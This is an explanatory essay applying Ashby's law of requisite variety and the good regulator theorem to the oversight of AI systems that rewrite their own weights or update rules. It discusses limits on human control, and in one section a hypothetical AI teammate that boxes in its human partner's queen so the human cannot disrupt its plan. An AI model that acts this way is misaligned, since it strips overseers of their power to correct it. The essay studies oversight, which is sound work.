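# Requisite variety, second-order cybernetics and the oversight of systems that change their own rules

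## Controllers, rules and oversight: the terms of the question

Cybernetics is the study of how machines, living things and organisations regulate themselves and one another. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948 and defined it as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine". Much of its vocabulary comes from W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester. His *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) develops the subject from basic ideas, using only elementary algebra.

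Ashby thought cybernetics was overdue because, for two centuries, scientists had mostly studied systems that they could take apart, varying one factor at a time. That method does not work on a brain, an ant-hill or a national economy, where altering one factor immediately alters many others. Engineers also described an automatic pilot in one set of words and physiologists described the cerebellum in another, which made it hard to see what the two had in common. Cybernetics gave them shared terms. It also shifted attention from the one thing a machine will do next to everything it could do, and Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities its variety. He tried out these ideas in his 1948 homeostat, a machine that changed its own connections at random until its readings settled within limits.

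Seventy years later, AI safety researchers are arguing about machines that change themselves in far more elaborate ways. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, trace today's safety methods back to Wiener and say that these methods suit systems whose way of learning stays fixed. Whether the newer systems are different in kind, and whether the usual methods of oversight fail on them, is hard to discuss without a few of Ashby's terms, which a thermostat is enough to explain.

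### A thermostat in Ashby's terms

Suppose a room has a heater that is on whenever the room is colder than the set point and off otherwise. The room gains one degree every ten minutes when the heater is on and loses one when it is off.

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that, together with its input, settles what it does next. In this simplified room the temperature alone will do. A *transformation*, or rule, is the mapping from the present state and input to the next state. Ashby usually wrote his out as tables, and the thermostat's looks like this:

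| Temperature now | 18° | 19° | 20° | 21° | 22° | 23° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes later, set point 20° | 19° | 20° | 19° | 20° | 21° | 22° |
| Ten minutes later, set point 23° | 19° | 20° | 21° | 22° | 23° | 22° |

With the lower set point, a room that starts at 18° warms to 20°, then fluctuates between 19° and 20° indefinitely. With the higher set point, it warms past 20° and fluctuates between 22° and 23°. Each row is a complete rule, and the set point determines which row applies. A quantity that selects the rule in this way is called a *parameter*, and a machine that has one is called a machine with input.

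The word "change" has two meanings here. A change in the room from 18° to 19° is the machine's behaviour, while turning the dial moves the machine from one row to the other and so changes its way of behaving. Ashby wrote that this distinction "must on no account be slighted", and he gave a test for it. If the rule is written as equations, with the next values on the left and the present values on the right, anything that appears only on the right is a parameter.

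The test depends on what the writer of the equations chooses to include. Ashby's example is a pendulum 40 cm long. An experimenter releases it from 30° and records its angle every quarter of a second, getting 10° and then −24°, on the other side. To check the second step, the experimenter holds the pendulum still at 10° and lets go. A quarter of a second later it is at 3°. The same state has led to two different successors, which no rule of this kind allows. Adding angular velocity to the description gives each state one successor again. The experimenter still leaves out the pendulum's temperature, its chemical composition and the film of moisture on it. A system, in Ashby's sense, is a list of variables that someone has chosen, and the *system boundary* is the choice of what goes on the list and what counts as surroundings.

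Suppose the thermostat has a timer that lowers the set point at eleven every night. If the hour is not on the list of variables, the room's rule changes at eleven, but if it is, a single, longer table covers day and night with no change of rule. Both descriptions predict the same temperatures. Much of the disagreement over self-changing AI is about which kind of list an overseer should use.

### Weights, activations, and what training does

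A neural network, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is a very large calculation. It takes in numbers that stand for text or images, combines them with stored numbers called *weights*, and passes the results through many layers to an output. A large language model has billions of weights, which stay the same from one task to the next. The intermediate results, called *activations*, last only as long as the task.

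Training sets the weights. A training program runs the network on examples, scores the output, and nudges every weight in the direction that improves the score. The score is the *criterion*: developers call it a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better. The recipe for the nudge is the *update rule*. In its simplest form, gradient descent, it reads

w′ = w − ηg

where w is a weight, w′ is its next value, g is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

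Under Ashby's test, the weights are part of the state during training, because w appears on the left of the equation. In ordinary use, the equation is a′ = f(a, x, w), where a stands for the activations and x for the input. Here w appears only on the right, so the weights are parameters. Engineers call them "parameters" in both situations, which hides the change.

Downes (2026) explains in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that developers normally freeze a large language model after training, so it is used as a fixed-weight system.

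### Four things that can change during use

Imagine a thermostat that learns. Whenever an occupant turns the dial, the device moves its stored set point halfway to the new figure. The maker chose "halfway" because people in trials turned the dial least often with that rule. The room's temperature corresponds to a neural network's activations, the stored set point to a weight, "halfway" to the update rule, and the count of dial turns to the criterion. Any one of these could change without the others. For example, the maker could replace "halfway" with "a tenth of the way", or use the gas bill as the criterion instead of the count of dial turns.

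A neural network's activations change all the time, even when its weights are fixed. For example, after a user tells a chatbot how to spell a name, later replies in the same conversation spell it correctly, though the weights haven't changed. Many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with tools) also write notes to a file and read them back days later, again without changing the weights. Whether the file is part of the agent's state or its input depends on where the system boundary is drawn.

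Changes to the weights during use are rarer. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes for general readers a case published in November 2026 by a team led by Jiajun Fan. The researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, to its graded answers on maths problems, and to a means of running itself. The model found an internal direction, roughly a pattern of activations, that separated finished answers from answers that had hit the length limit. It then weakened that direction in its own weights, and its accuracy rose by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had not seen. The edit used no gradient descent, and the network's own reasoning took the place of the update rule. The case is hard to classify because the same network works out the edit and receives it, and an edited network might well work out its next edit differently.

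Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) give a cleaner example of a changing update rule in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Their learner has a set of update rules, such as plain gradient descent and a more elaborate method, and at each step it switches to whichever scores best on the evidence so far. They point out that in classical learning theory the weights adapt but the update rule is usually fixed in advance.

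The criterion can do two jobs. One score may guide small adjustments to the weights, while another determines whether a larger change, such as a new update rule, is kept. Wang and colleagues call the first score loss and the second utility, and they do not assume that the two agree. A system that first keeps edits that raise its accuracy, and later keeps edits that cut its running costs, has changed its utility even if its loss is the same.

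Their full scheme has five headings, including the network's wiring and the hardware it runs on. For oversight, a change of wiring can be grouped with a change of weights, since either one alters what the network computes from a given input.

Most of the confusion about self-changing AI comes from failing to distinguish between a system's activations, its weights, its update rule and its criterion for accepting changes. The remark that chatbots have always adapted to their users is about activations, while warnings about systems that rewrite how they learn are about the update rule or the criterion, so both can be true and neither refutes the other. Here, a *self-modifying system* is one whose own operation changes its weights, its update rule or the test by which it accepts changes, which excludes a chatbot that only remembers the conversation.

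### Oversight that assumes the system stays the same

An overseer is whoever tests, watches, limits, corrects or stops a system, along with the tools they use. In oversight designed around fixed rules, the overseer tests or approves the system at one time and relies on the result later, assuming the system is still the one that passed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static once in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The designer of a learned system shows that it is safe before it flies. Data collected in service may be used to train a better version, but that version must go through assurance again. This process doesn't work for learning AI, because nobody can qualify every version. The FAA concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning itself, which it treats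 as a research topic. It suggests that such systems may need new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification.

European law has a similar starting point. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. Under *Recital 128*, in the European Commission's text, a system changed in a way that may affect its compliance counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. Changes to systems that keep learning after sale are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. For medical devices, Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, a law firm's note, calls the combined effect of the AI Act and the medical device rules unclear. Little of this is in force yet. According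 to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, lawmakers have agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

CERRE also uses hypothetical cases to show how hard it can be to say whether a system is still the same, even when it doesn't modify itself. In one, a retailer's HR department lowers the cut-off score for shortlisting candidates, using a setting the vendor provides. As with turning the thermostat's dial, only a setting has changed. The code and training data are the same, but the risks may change. In another, a hospital runs several AI systems in a chain, and the vendor of the first, which scores patients' surgical risk, recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. A second system, which raises the alarm when patients deteriorate after surgery, uses that score as an input and may now perform worse, although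 nobody has altered it. Whether this counts as a change to the system depends on whether the system is defined as the alarm system alone or the whole chain. General-purpose systems pose a more basic problem because they usually have no initial assessment to compare later versions with.

### The question in two parts

Does a system that changes its own rules differ in kind from one with fixed weights, and does it defeat oversight designed around fixed rules? A yes to either question does not settle the other, though people often treat them as one. A learning system might be a different kind of object and still be manageable, if overseers tested something other than its present behaviour or capped the changes it could make. Conversely, a thermostat that someone turns up to 30° after an inspection is still the same kind of machine, but the inspector's report is no longer a guide to the room's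 temperature.

Four views compete over the answers.

1. A rule that changes is only part of a larger rule that does not; this was Ashby's own argument in 1962, and Shalizi's *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* sums up the result as "a different, unchanging rule than you first thought".
2. The overseer belongs to the system under study and cannot read the machine from a neutral position outside it, which is the lesson some draw from second-order cybernetics, the branch that Heinz von Foerster and others developed from the late 1960s.
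3. A system that changes how it learns is a different object, because tests certify its present behaviour while its safety depends on the learner that will produce its later behaviour, as Wang and colleagues argue.
4. Overseers can cope with such a system if they fix, before it runs, the limits of what it may turn into, an approach for which Wang and colleagues supply a theorem and the AI Act's exception for planned changes supplies a legal version.

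Wang, Dorchen and Jin wrote the main works behind both of the last two without contradiction, because they can accept a difference in kind and still deny that it puts a system beyond oversight. Ashby's argument, if sound, answers only the question about kinds, and the thermostat at 30° shows how much that leaves open.

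## What the law of requisite variety proves

An overseer can respond to a system in a limited number of ways, such as approving it, refusing it, correcting it or switching it off. Ashby's 1956 law of requisite variety sets a minimum on how many different responses a regulator needs. Ashby did not prove that a controller must be as complex as whatever it controls, though writers on AI often cite the law for that idea. Goldstein complains in *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference* that many citations of the law distort what Ashby wrote or barely connect with it.

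### The table game

Ashby briefly sets regulation aside and describes a game between two players, D and R, who use a table of letters. D picks a row. R sees the row, then picks a column. The letter where the two meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could get *b* or *c* every time just as easily.

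Not every table is so kind, and there is little to say about all possible tables at once. Ashby therefore looked at tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. If R sticks to one column of such a table, every change of row changes the outcome, so R has to pay attention. Here is a small one, with six rows and three columns:

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
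| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | d | a | e |
| 3 | f | g | a |
| 4 | h | d | f |
| 5 | g | h | d |
| 6 | j | m | n |

Suppose D eventually plays every row, and R wants as few different outcomes as possible. R must choose one cell in each of the six rows. A letter appears at most once in each of the three columns, so R can choose the same letter at most three times and therefore needs at least two letters. The law of requisite variety is the general result that, with r rows and c columns, there are at least r/c different outcomes.

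R may not be able to reach the minimum even with enough responses, because they also have to be the right ones. In this table R can get *a* from rows 1, 2 and 3, but no two of rows 1, 4 and 6 have a letter in common, so the best play leaves three outcomes (*a*, *h* and *j*, for instance) rather than the minimum of two.

Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". No new invention can overturn it, because it is a fact about arranging letters in a rectangular table, much as four objects can form a square and three cannot. Filling in the table does require experiments, to find out which disturbances occur and what each response does about them. Ashby claimed that Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly called total, had only one man-power as a regulator, and added that the future would have to test whether this was true. Only the assumption that Germany fitted the table needed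 testing. Anyone who applies the law to AI makes an assumption of the same kind.

### Bits, entropy and repeated outcomes

If variety is a base-2 logarithm, measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcome) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

If D's variety is fixed, only more variety in R's moves can lower the minimum variety of outcomes. Ashby summarized this as "variety can destroy variety".

Counting treats a daily nuisance and a once-a-century disaster alike. To allow for how often things happen, Ashby proved the law again using Claude Shannon's *entropy*, written H. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: it equals log₂ n for n equally likely possibilities, and is smaller when some are likelier than others. H(D|R) is the uncertainty that remains about D once R is known. Let E be the outcome. The ban on repeats becomes the condition that, for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain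 as the disturbance: H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). Then

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The first two expressions are equal because each is the joint uncertainty of D and R. The next step uses the condition, and the last holds because knowing R can never make E more uncertain on average. Rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

The quantity in square brackets is the information that R's moves carry about D's. Unlike the count of rows and columns, this version shows that responses help only if they depend on the disturbance. A regulator that picks at random from a thousand responses has a large H(R), but H(R|D) is just as large, so the bracket is zero and the regulator achieves nothing. This is why Ashby remarked that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its "capacity as a channel of communication".

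Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, later proved a related result for dynamical systems. A controller that observes a system can remove more uncertainty than one that acts without looking, but the improvement is at most the information it gathers. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) gives the formula:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

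Here ΔH(closed) is the uncertainty a controller removes when it observes the system, ΔH(open) is the most it can remove without observing, and I(X;C) is the information the controller C has about the system's state X. The longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains that each bit of information the controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

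The ΔH(open) term is a reminder that some regulation requires no observation at all. Ashby allowed for this too, by dropping the ban on repeats. In another of his tables, with five rows, one column reads *a*, *a*, *a*, *a*, *b*. If D never plays the fifth row, R can choose that column every time without looking. Suppose each outcome can appear up to k times in a column. R can then choose the same letter up to k times per column, and the minimum falls to r/(kc), or in bits

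V(outcome) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R)

People who quote the law usually leave out k, but k can matter more than any other term in the formula when a system changes its own rules.

### An overseer's version of the game

Suppose a bakery uses an AI agent to order flour, and the agent's orders exceed what the bakery needs by 0 to 15 sacks. The manager who oversees the agent can send back up to 15 sacks. D is the surplus, R is the number of sacks the manager returns, and the outcome is the surplus left in the storeroom. For any fixed number of returned sacks, each surplus leaves a different amount behind, so no outcome repeats in a column. There are sixteen possible surpluses and sixteen possible responses, including returning none, so the minimum number of distinct outcomes is 16/16, or one. The manager achieves this minimum by returning exactly the surplus.

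If the agent can change its own ordering rule and four rules are possible, sixteen surpluses under each rule make 64 situations. Whether that is a problem depends on what the rules do.

In one version, the new rules make the agent order one, two or three extra pallets, each holding sixteen sacks. The surplus can now be anything from 0 to 63 sacks, and each amount needs its own response. The manager still has only the trolley. The minimum is therefore 64/16, or four outcomes, which the manager achieves by clearing the loose sacks and leaving zero, one, two or three full pallets. In bits, the minimum is 6 − 4 = 2.

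In another version, the four rules are different ways of forecasting demand, and the surplus stays between 0 and 15 sacks under all of them. There are still 64 situations, but returning five sacks corrects a surplus of five whichever rule the agent used. Each outcome now appears four times in each column, so k = 4 and the minimum number of outcomes is 64/(4 × 16) = 1. The manager can always correct the surplus without learning that the agent changed its rule.

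The manager also has to know which response is needed. In the example with the extra pallets, replacing the trolley with a van that can return from 0 to 63 sacks gives the manager 64 possible responses. But if the delivery note gives only the number of loose sacks, the manager can distinguish only sixteen cases and so can use only sixteen of those responses. At least four outcomes remain, as before. Adding the number of pallets to the note solves the problem.

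Under the law, a change of rule makes an overseer's job harder only if it calls for more distinct responses, or if the overseer can't tell which of them to use. An agent with a single fixed rule that produced surpluses from 0 to 63 would give the manager the same table as the agent that added pallets.

The bakery example assumes that someone has listed the four rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often don't know in advance how much variety they will face, and that a social system with enough variety today may not have enough tomorrow. If an agent can arrive at a rule that nobody thought of, the manager's table is missing rows, and a calculation from the listed rows may be too optimistic.

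### Noise, unknown starting points and late news

Counting the agent's rule as part of the disturbance follows the way Ashby dealt with everything that did not at first fit his game. D can have several components, as when a cyclist copes with traffic and gusts of wind at once. If a machine runs on an unsteady mains voltage, the same disturbance and the same response can lead to different outcomes on different days, so Ashby moves the boundary and counts the voltage as a component of D. When nobody can standardise the initial state of a large system, that unknown state also becomes part of D. In the bakery, D became a pair made up of the surplus and the rule.

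Ashby said that nobody can get rid of noise "magically by merely thinking differently about it". With more components in D, the regulator needs a more complicated way of turning disturbances into responses, and it still has to find out what the new components are. His example was a railway signalman in fog, who knows that fog has come down but can't see where the trains are. An overseer who learns that a system has updated itself, but not what the update did, has the same difficulty.

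The game also lets R see D's move before the outcome happens, which many regulators can't do. When someone puts a cold flask in a water bath, the thermostat can react only once the water has begun to cool. Ashby called this regulation by error and showed that it can't be perfect. The regulator gets its information about disturbances through the quantity it is meant to hold constant, so the better it regulates, the less information it gets. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, contrast this with a cow in a blast of icy air. The cow's skin senses the cold and its body produces heat at once, so the temperature in its brain rises without falling first.

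Regulation by error still works well when harm builds gradually, because the regulator can respond to small errors before they become large. A manager who checks the storeroom once a week will always have some surplus flour, but can keep it from filling the room. The method doesn't work against a harm that arrives all at once.

### How complex a regulator has to be

The popular version of the law appears in recent work on AI agents. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in companies, says the law requires the variety of a regulator's responses to match the variety of the disturbances. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write it as V(R) ≥ V(E), where V(E) is the number of distinguishable states of the system being controlled. They conclude that a regulator with fewer states than its environment can't neutralise every disturbance.

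That holds only if no outcome repeats in a column and only one outcome is acceptable. When the four rules differed only in their forecasting, the manager dealt with 64 situations using sixteen responses. With the extra pallets, four outcomes remained, but if the storeroom has space for three pallets, the manager may not mind which one occurs. In general, if m outcomes are acceptable, the law requires only r/(km) responses. Ashby's examples include a tortoise, whose shell reduces the effect of all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing while the tortoise does nothing. A domestic thermostat has two responses, although the air molecules in the room have more possible arrangements than anyone could count, and almost all of them make no difference to whether the heater should be on.

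For each disturbance, a regulator needs at least one response that keeps the essential variables within limits, and a way of knowing when to use it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a controller can do from what it will do. A powerful heating system may have a setting that stops it from ever using full power, and only the power it uses helps in a blizzard. They also note that a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep at every moment. The shepherd needs responses for the ways the flock might go astray, which are far fewer than the possible positions of fifty sheep.

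There is some truth in the slogan, but it concerns a difficulty that the law doesn't measure. An overseer with one off-switch has two responses, or one bit of variety, but deciding when to press the switch could require a very fine judgement about what a system is doing. The law sets a minimum on the number of responses and on the information they must carry, but it leaves out the work of extracting that information from millions of lines of code or from a plausible argument.

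### Control over more capable systems

*The Queen's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a much larger conclusion from Ashby's law, which it says "suggests fundamental limits to human control over more capable systems". The essay describes a chess match in which an AI plays White against a team of a human and an AI. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. If the AI teammate aims only to win, it may box the queen in so that its weaker partner can't disrupt its plan. The human can still make any legal move with the queen, but the moves no longer matter much. A reader asked in the comments how the law leads to limits on control, and guessed that the human was meant to be the regulator and the AI the source of disturbance.

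On that reading, the conclusion needs two more premises. The first is that more capable systems create more situations that call for different human responses, and the second is that the overseer's resources don't keep up. Greater capability doesn't guarantee the first, since a chess program that beats every amateur produces only one result against them, while a beginner produces wins, draws and losses. R stands for everything the overseer uses, including tools and other AI systems, so the limits of one unaided person don't establish the second premise.

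When both premises hold, the law sets a strict limit on regulation. In an exercise in Ashby's book, a general faces an army of ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers report to the general, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. The general therefore receives 576,000 bits of intelligence a day about ten million bits of manoeuvre, so complete regulation is impossible. Better intelligence wouldn't be enough either, because the general can dictate only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. People reviewing the work of thousands of fast AI agents could easily be in the same position. Generals still win battles, though, because most of what an enemy division does on a given day requires no change of orders.

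The law therefore supports the essay's claim only conditionally. The chess story is a separate argument for the claim, and a better one than the law. In Ashby's game, the table is given and neither player can alter it, but an AI that boxes in the queen alters the table by making all the human's columns nearly the same. Ashby's terms can describe that danger, but whether an AI would do this depends on its aims and abilities, which counting rows and columns can't establish.

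### The good regulator theorem

Fourteen years after his book, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant turned from how many responses a regulator needs to what information it needs. Their paper's title, which people have quoted ever since, says that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The claim is appealing for oversight because, if it is true, an overseer whose model is wrong can't be a good regulator.

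Conant and Ashby consider a system whose state S varies at random, a regulator that observes S and makes a response R, and an outcome Z that depends only on R and S. The response may be random, with probabilities that depend on S. They count regulation as successful when it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible.

The proof relies on the fact that entropy always falls when probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one. Suppose the regulator's response is fixed in 80% of cases, with 50% of all cases leading to outcome *a* and 30% to outcome *b*. In the remaining 20%, the regulator tosses a coin between a response that leads to *a* and one that leads to *b*. Then *a* happens 60% of the time and *b* 40%, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the regulator always chooses *a* instead of tossing the coin, the split becomes 70 to 30 and the entropy falls to 0.88 bits. A regulator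 that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible therefore can't choose at random between responses that lead to different outcomes. It might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this serves no purpose, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator "unnecessarily complex". Without this unnecessary randomness, each state of the system has exactly one response. The response is then a function of the state, and this function is what they mean by a model.

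The good regulator theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. A regulator that simply copied its input to its output would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to work out. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that even a regulator that always makes the same response can qualify. For example, R can play Ashby's column of four *a*'s without knowing anything about D. The same explanation borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F. This counts as "good" regulation because the entropy is very low, even though the heat would kill everyone in the room.

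Other critics agree that the theorem proves less than its title claims. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, say that it establishes only that the regulator acts deterministically, which they don't regard as meaningful evidence of a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, observe that even on its own terms it doesn't cover every good regulator, since it excludes unnecessarily complex ones. Their replacement theorem shows that whenever a regulator keeps things within a chosen set of good states, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. These beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the regulator. That seems the right answer to a reader of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, who objected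 that an ordinary room thermostat regulates well without modelling anything.

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two stages. In the first, the regulator has only partial data about the system. If it makes the best decisions on average and doesn't vary its behaviour needlessly, its response depends only on the probability of each system state given the data. This is still a result about behaviour, and it doesn't show that the regulator calculates those probabilities internally.

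The second stage does require an internal model, in the ordinary sense of the word. For example, an evaluator might test an AI system in January, keep a report and throw away the raw results. In June someone proposes a particular use for the system, and the evaluator has to approve or refuse it from the report alone. The report must be as short as possible while still allowing the best decision in every case. The possible requests are also varied enough that, whenever two sets of January results would support different probabilities about the system, at least one request would call for a different decision. Wentworth proves that under these conditions the report must contain exactly the probabilities that the January results support, in some encoding. If it left out any of that information, the evaluator could make a worse decision on some request, and any further information would make the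 report longer than necessary.

More recent work reaches similar conclusions about AI agents. Richens and colleagues show that an agent that performs well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an approximate model of how its environment changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that isn't told which environment it is in and must infer this from its history, so any knowledge of the environment must be in its memory. In all these results, the regulator needs a model because of the range of things it may have to do. An overseer who must be ready for any request therefore needs a model, though a rule of thumb might be enough for one narrow job.

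### When the overseer's model is out of date

Conant and Ashby's proof takes the probabilities of the system's states as constant, but they note that it also works for any period in which these are roughly constant. The best function from states to responses changes with the probabilities, so a time-varying system needs a time-varying model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* disagrees, and holds that the best regulator stays the same when the probabilities change.

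A small example shows when each is right. Suppose one situation always ends in red, another always ends in green, and in a third the regulator can choose. To keep the entropy low, it should choose whichever colour is more common. If the first two situations then swap frequencies, the best response to the third is reversed, although the third hasn't changed. Conant and Ashby are therefore right in general. But if the regulator can get red in every situation, it can keep doing so whatever the frequencies are. An overseer therefore has to keep checking whether their responses are still the best available as the mix of situations shifts, unless they have a fully effective response to every situation.

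A self-modifying system can also change what a response achieves, which is worse than shifting the mix. The bakery manager has learned to send back the loose sacks, and this has always cleared the surplus. If the agent changes its forecasting method, sending them back still works, even though the manager doesn't know about the change. If the agent starts adding pallets, the manager still sends back only the loose sacks, and the storeroom begins to fill up.

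Wentworth's result shows why a better report wouldn't have been enough. The evaluator's report contains everything the January tests revealed about the model at that time. If the model has been rewriting its own weights since then, the June decision concerns different weights, and the right probabilities are those for whatever the January model could have become by June. To work them out, the evaluator would need to know how the model changes itself, which the January tests may not have covered.

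## First view: changing rules are a larger set of fixed rules

Early on, the term "self-organizing system" meant one that "changes its basic structure as a function of its experience and environment", according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*. That definition describes today's self-modifying AI systems quite well. Ashby, who helped bring the term into print, came to think that, strictly speaking, no machine could change itself in this way.

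The argument began in a four-page paper from 1947, which *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* credits with the first sustained use of "self-organizing" in print. Ashby used "organization" to mean a machine's rule. In a determinate machine each state has exactly one successor, and Ashby showed how such a machine can seem to change its organization if some of its variables move in steps. Such a variable holds one value for a long time and then jumps, as a fuse stays whole for years and then blows. An observer can easily overlook it while it holds still. When it jumps, the rest of the machine starts to follow a different rule, and the observer reports a new organization.

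### A lamp with a hidden counter

Suppose a lamp has a counter in its base that records how many times the bulb has come on. Until the count reaches three, the bulb switches between off and on every second. After that, the bulb stays as it is. If the lamp starts with the bulb off and the count at zero, an observer who looks once a second sees off, on, off, on, off, on, and then only on.

An observer who can see only the bulb needs two tables to describe this. (To fill in the last row, the observer turns the bulb off by hand and finds that it stays off.)

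| Bulb now | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| One second later, during the first five seconds | On | Off |
| One second later, after that | Off | On |

This observer concludes that the lamp changed its rule after five seconds. Another observer opens the base and writes down the bulb and the count together:

| Bulb and count now | Off, 0 | On, 1 | Off, 1 | On, 2 | Off, 2 | On, 3 | Off, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
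| One second later | On, 1 | Off, 1 | On, 2 | Off, 2 | On, 3 | On, 3 | Off, 3 |

This table covers the lamp's whole life and never changes. Like Ashby's experimenter with the pendulum, the observer who saw only the bulb had too short a list of variables. Tallying the flashes would have made up for the missing counter, but only if the observer had watched from the start.

### The argument of 1962

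Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, extended the point to every machine. Ashby had no quarrel with using the word for separate parts that join up. The objection was to a stronger sense, in which a machine changes itself from a bad way of behaving to a good one. "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense", Ashby wrote, in a passage that Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes. The reasoning has six steps:

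1. A machine's organization is the rule that takes its present state to its next state.
2. To organize itself, a machine must at the very least change this rule.
3. Which rule applies at a given moment depends either on the machine's own state or on an input from outside.
4. If it depends on the state, the machine has had one unchanging rule all along, and the observer had the wrong one.
5. If it depends on an outside input, the rule does change, but the machine didn't change it.
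6. If the observer redraws the system boundary to include the source of the input, the rule depends only on the state again, and there is still one unchanging rule.

The fourth step needs a proof, which is short. Write f_s for the rule that applies when the machine is in state s. The next state is then f_s(s). Now define a new rule, F(s) = f_s(s). It gives every state exactly one successor, and it is the same rule at all times. The sixth step works in the same way. If x is the outside input, the machine follows s′ = f_x(s). If x has a rule of its own, x′ = g(s, x), then the pair follows a single mapping:

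(s, x) → (f_x(s), g(s, x))

In a version of the lamp with no counter, a caretaker presses a button after the third flash to stop the blinking. The lamp's rule does change, but the caretaker changes it. If the caretaker always presses the button after the third flash, one table can describe the lamp and the caretaker together. It has the same seven columns as before, with the caretaker's count in place of the counter. In Ashby's phrase, "the self must be enlarged" to include the outside agent.

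The argument still holds if a rule depends on the time or on chance. A clock is one more variable, as the thermostat with the timer showed, and Ashby's theory allowed for machines that follow fixed probabilities. If the lamp tossed a coin every second to decide whether to stop blinking, the entries in its table would be fixed probabilities. The argument therefore also covers a system that makes random edits to itself and keeps the ones that work.

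Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first step, which identifies a machine's organization with the rule for a complete list of variables. People who use "organization" to mean the rule governing the bulb alone can truthfully say that the organization changed. Ashby's earlier distinction between a machine's behaviour and its way of behaving also still holds, because a change in the way of behaving, described with a short list of variables, is behaviour when described with a longer one. No experiment could decide between the two descriptions, because they predict the same flashes. In *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Cosma Shalizi doubts that Ashby's sense is what most people mean by self-organization.

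The argument does exclude a machine with an inner power to change its rule independently of its state and surroundings. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a reprint of the 1962 paper, says that Ashby regarded this idea as "a bit of superfluous metaphysics". Excluding it is of some use to an overseer, because if an AI system starts to follow a different rule, some variable accounts for the change and someone can look for it.

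Berrisford goes further, concluding that nobody can change a system's rules from inside it. In his view, a separate, higher-level system has to make the change, much as two tennis players must stop the match, agree on a new rule and start again. Ashby's argument doesn't establish this, because it requires only a variable that accounts for the change. That variable can be part of the same machine and change while the machine is running, as the lamp's counter does. Engineers therefore have to build in a pause as a safeguard if someone is to review the change.

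### Programs that rewrite themselves

Alan Turing had made a closely related point to Ashby before the 1947 paper appeared. Turing was working on the ACE, an early digital computer, and Ashby wanted a machine that would try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them. In a letter of November 1946, quoted in *The Action of the Brain* (Greif, 2018), Turing replied that the ACE could do this "without altering the design of the machine itself", by remembering a suitable set of instructions. He granted that the brain might work by growing new connections, but said that in a model of the brain inside the ACE, the computer's construction would stay the same and "only the remembered data" would alter. Turing advised Ashby to experiment on the ACE instead of building a special machine, but Ashby built the homeostat anyway, according to ashby.info. Ashby conceded in a later letter, summarised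 in the Archives Hub catalogue, that the ACE could probably imitate it.

A three-line program shows how this works:

1. Add 1 to the total.
2. Increase the number in line 1 by one.
3. Go back to line 1.

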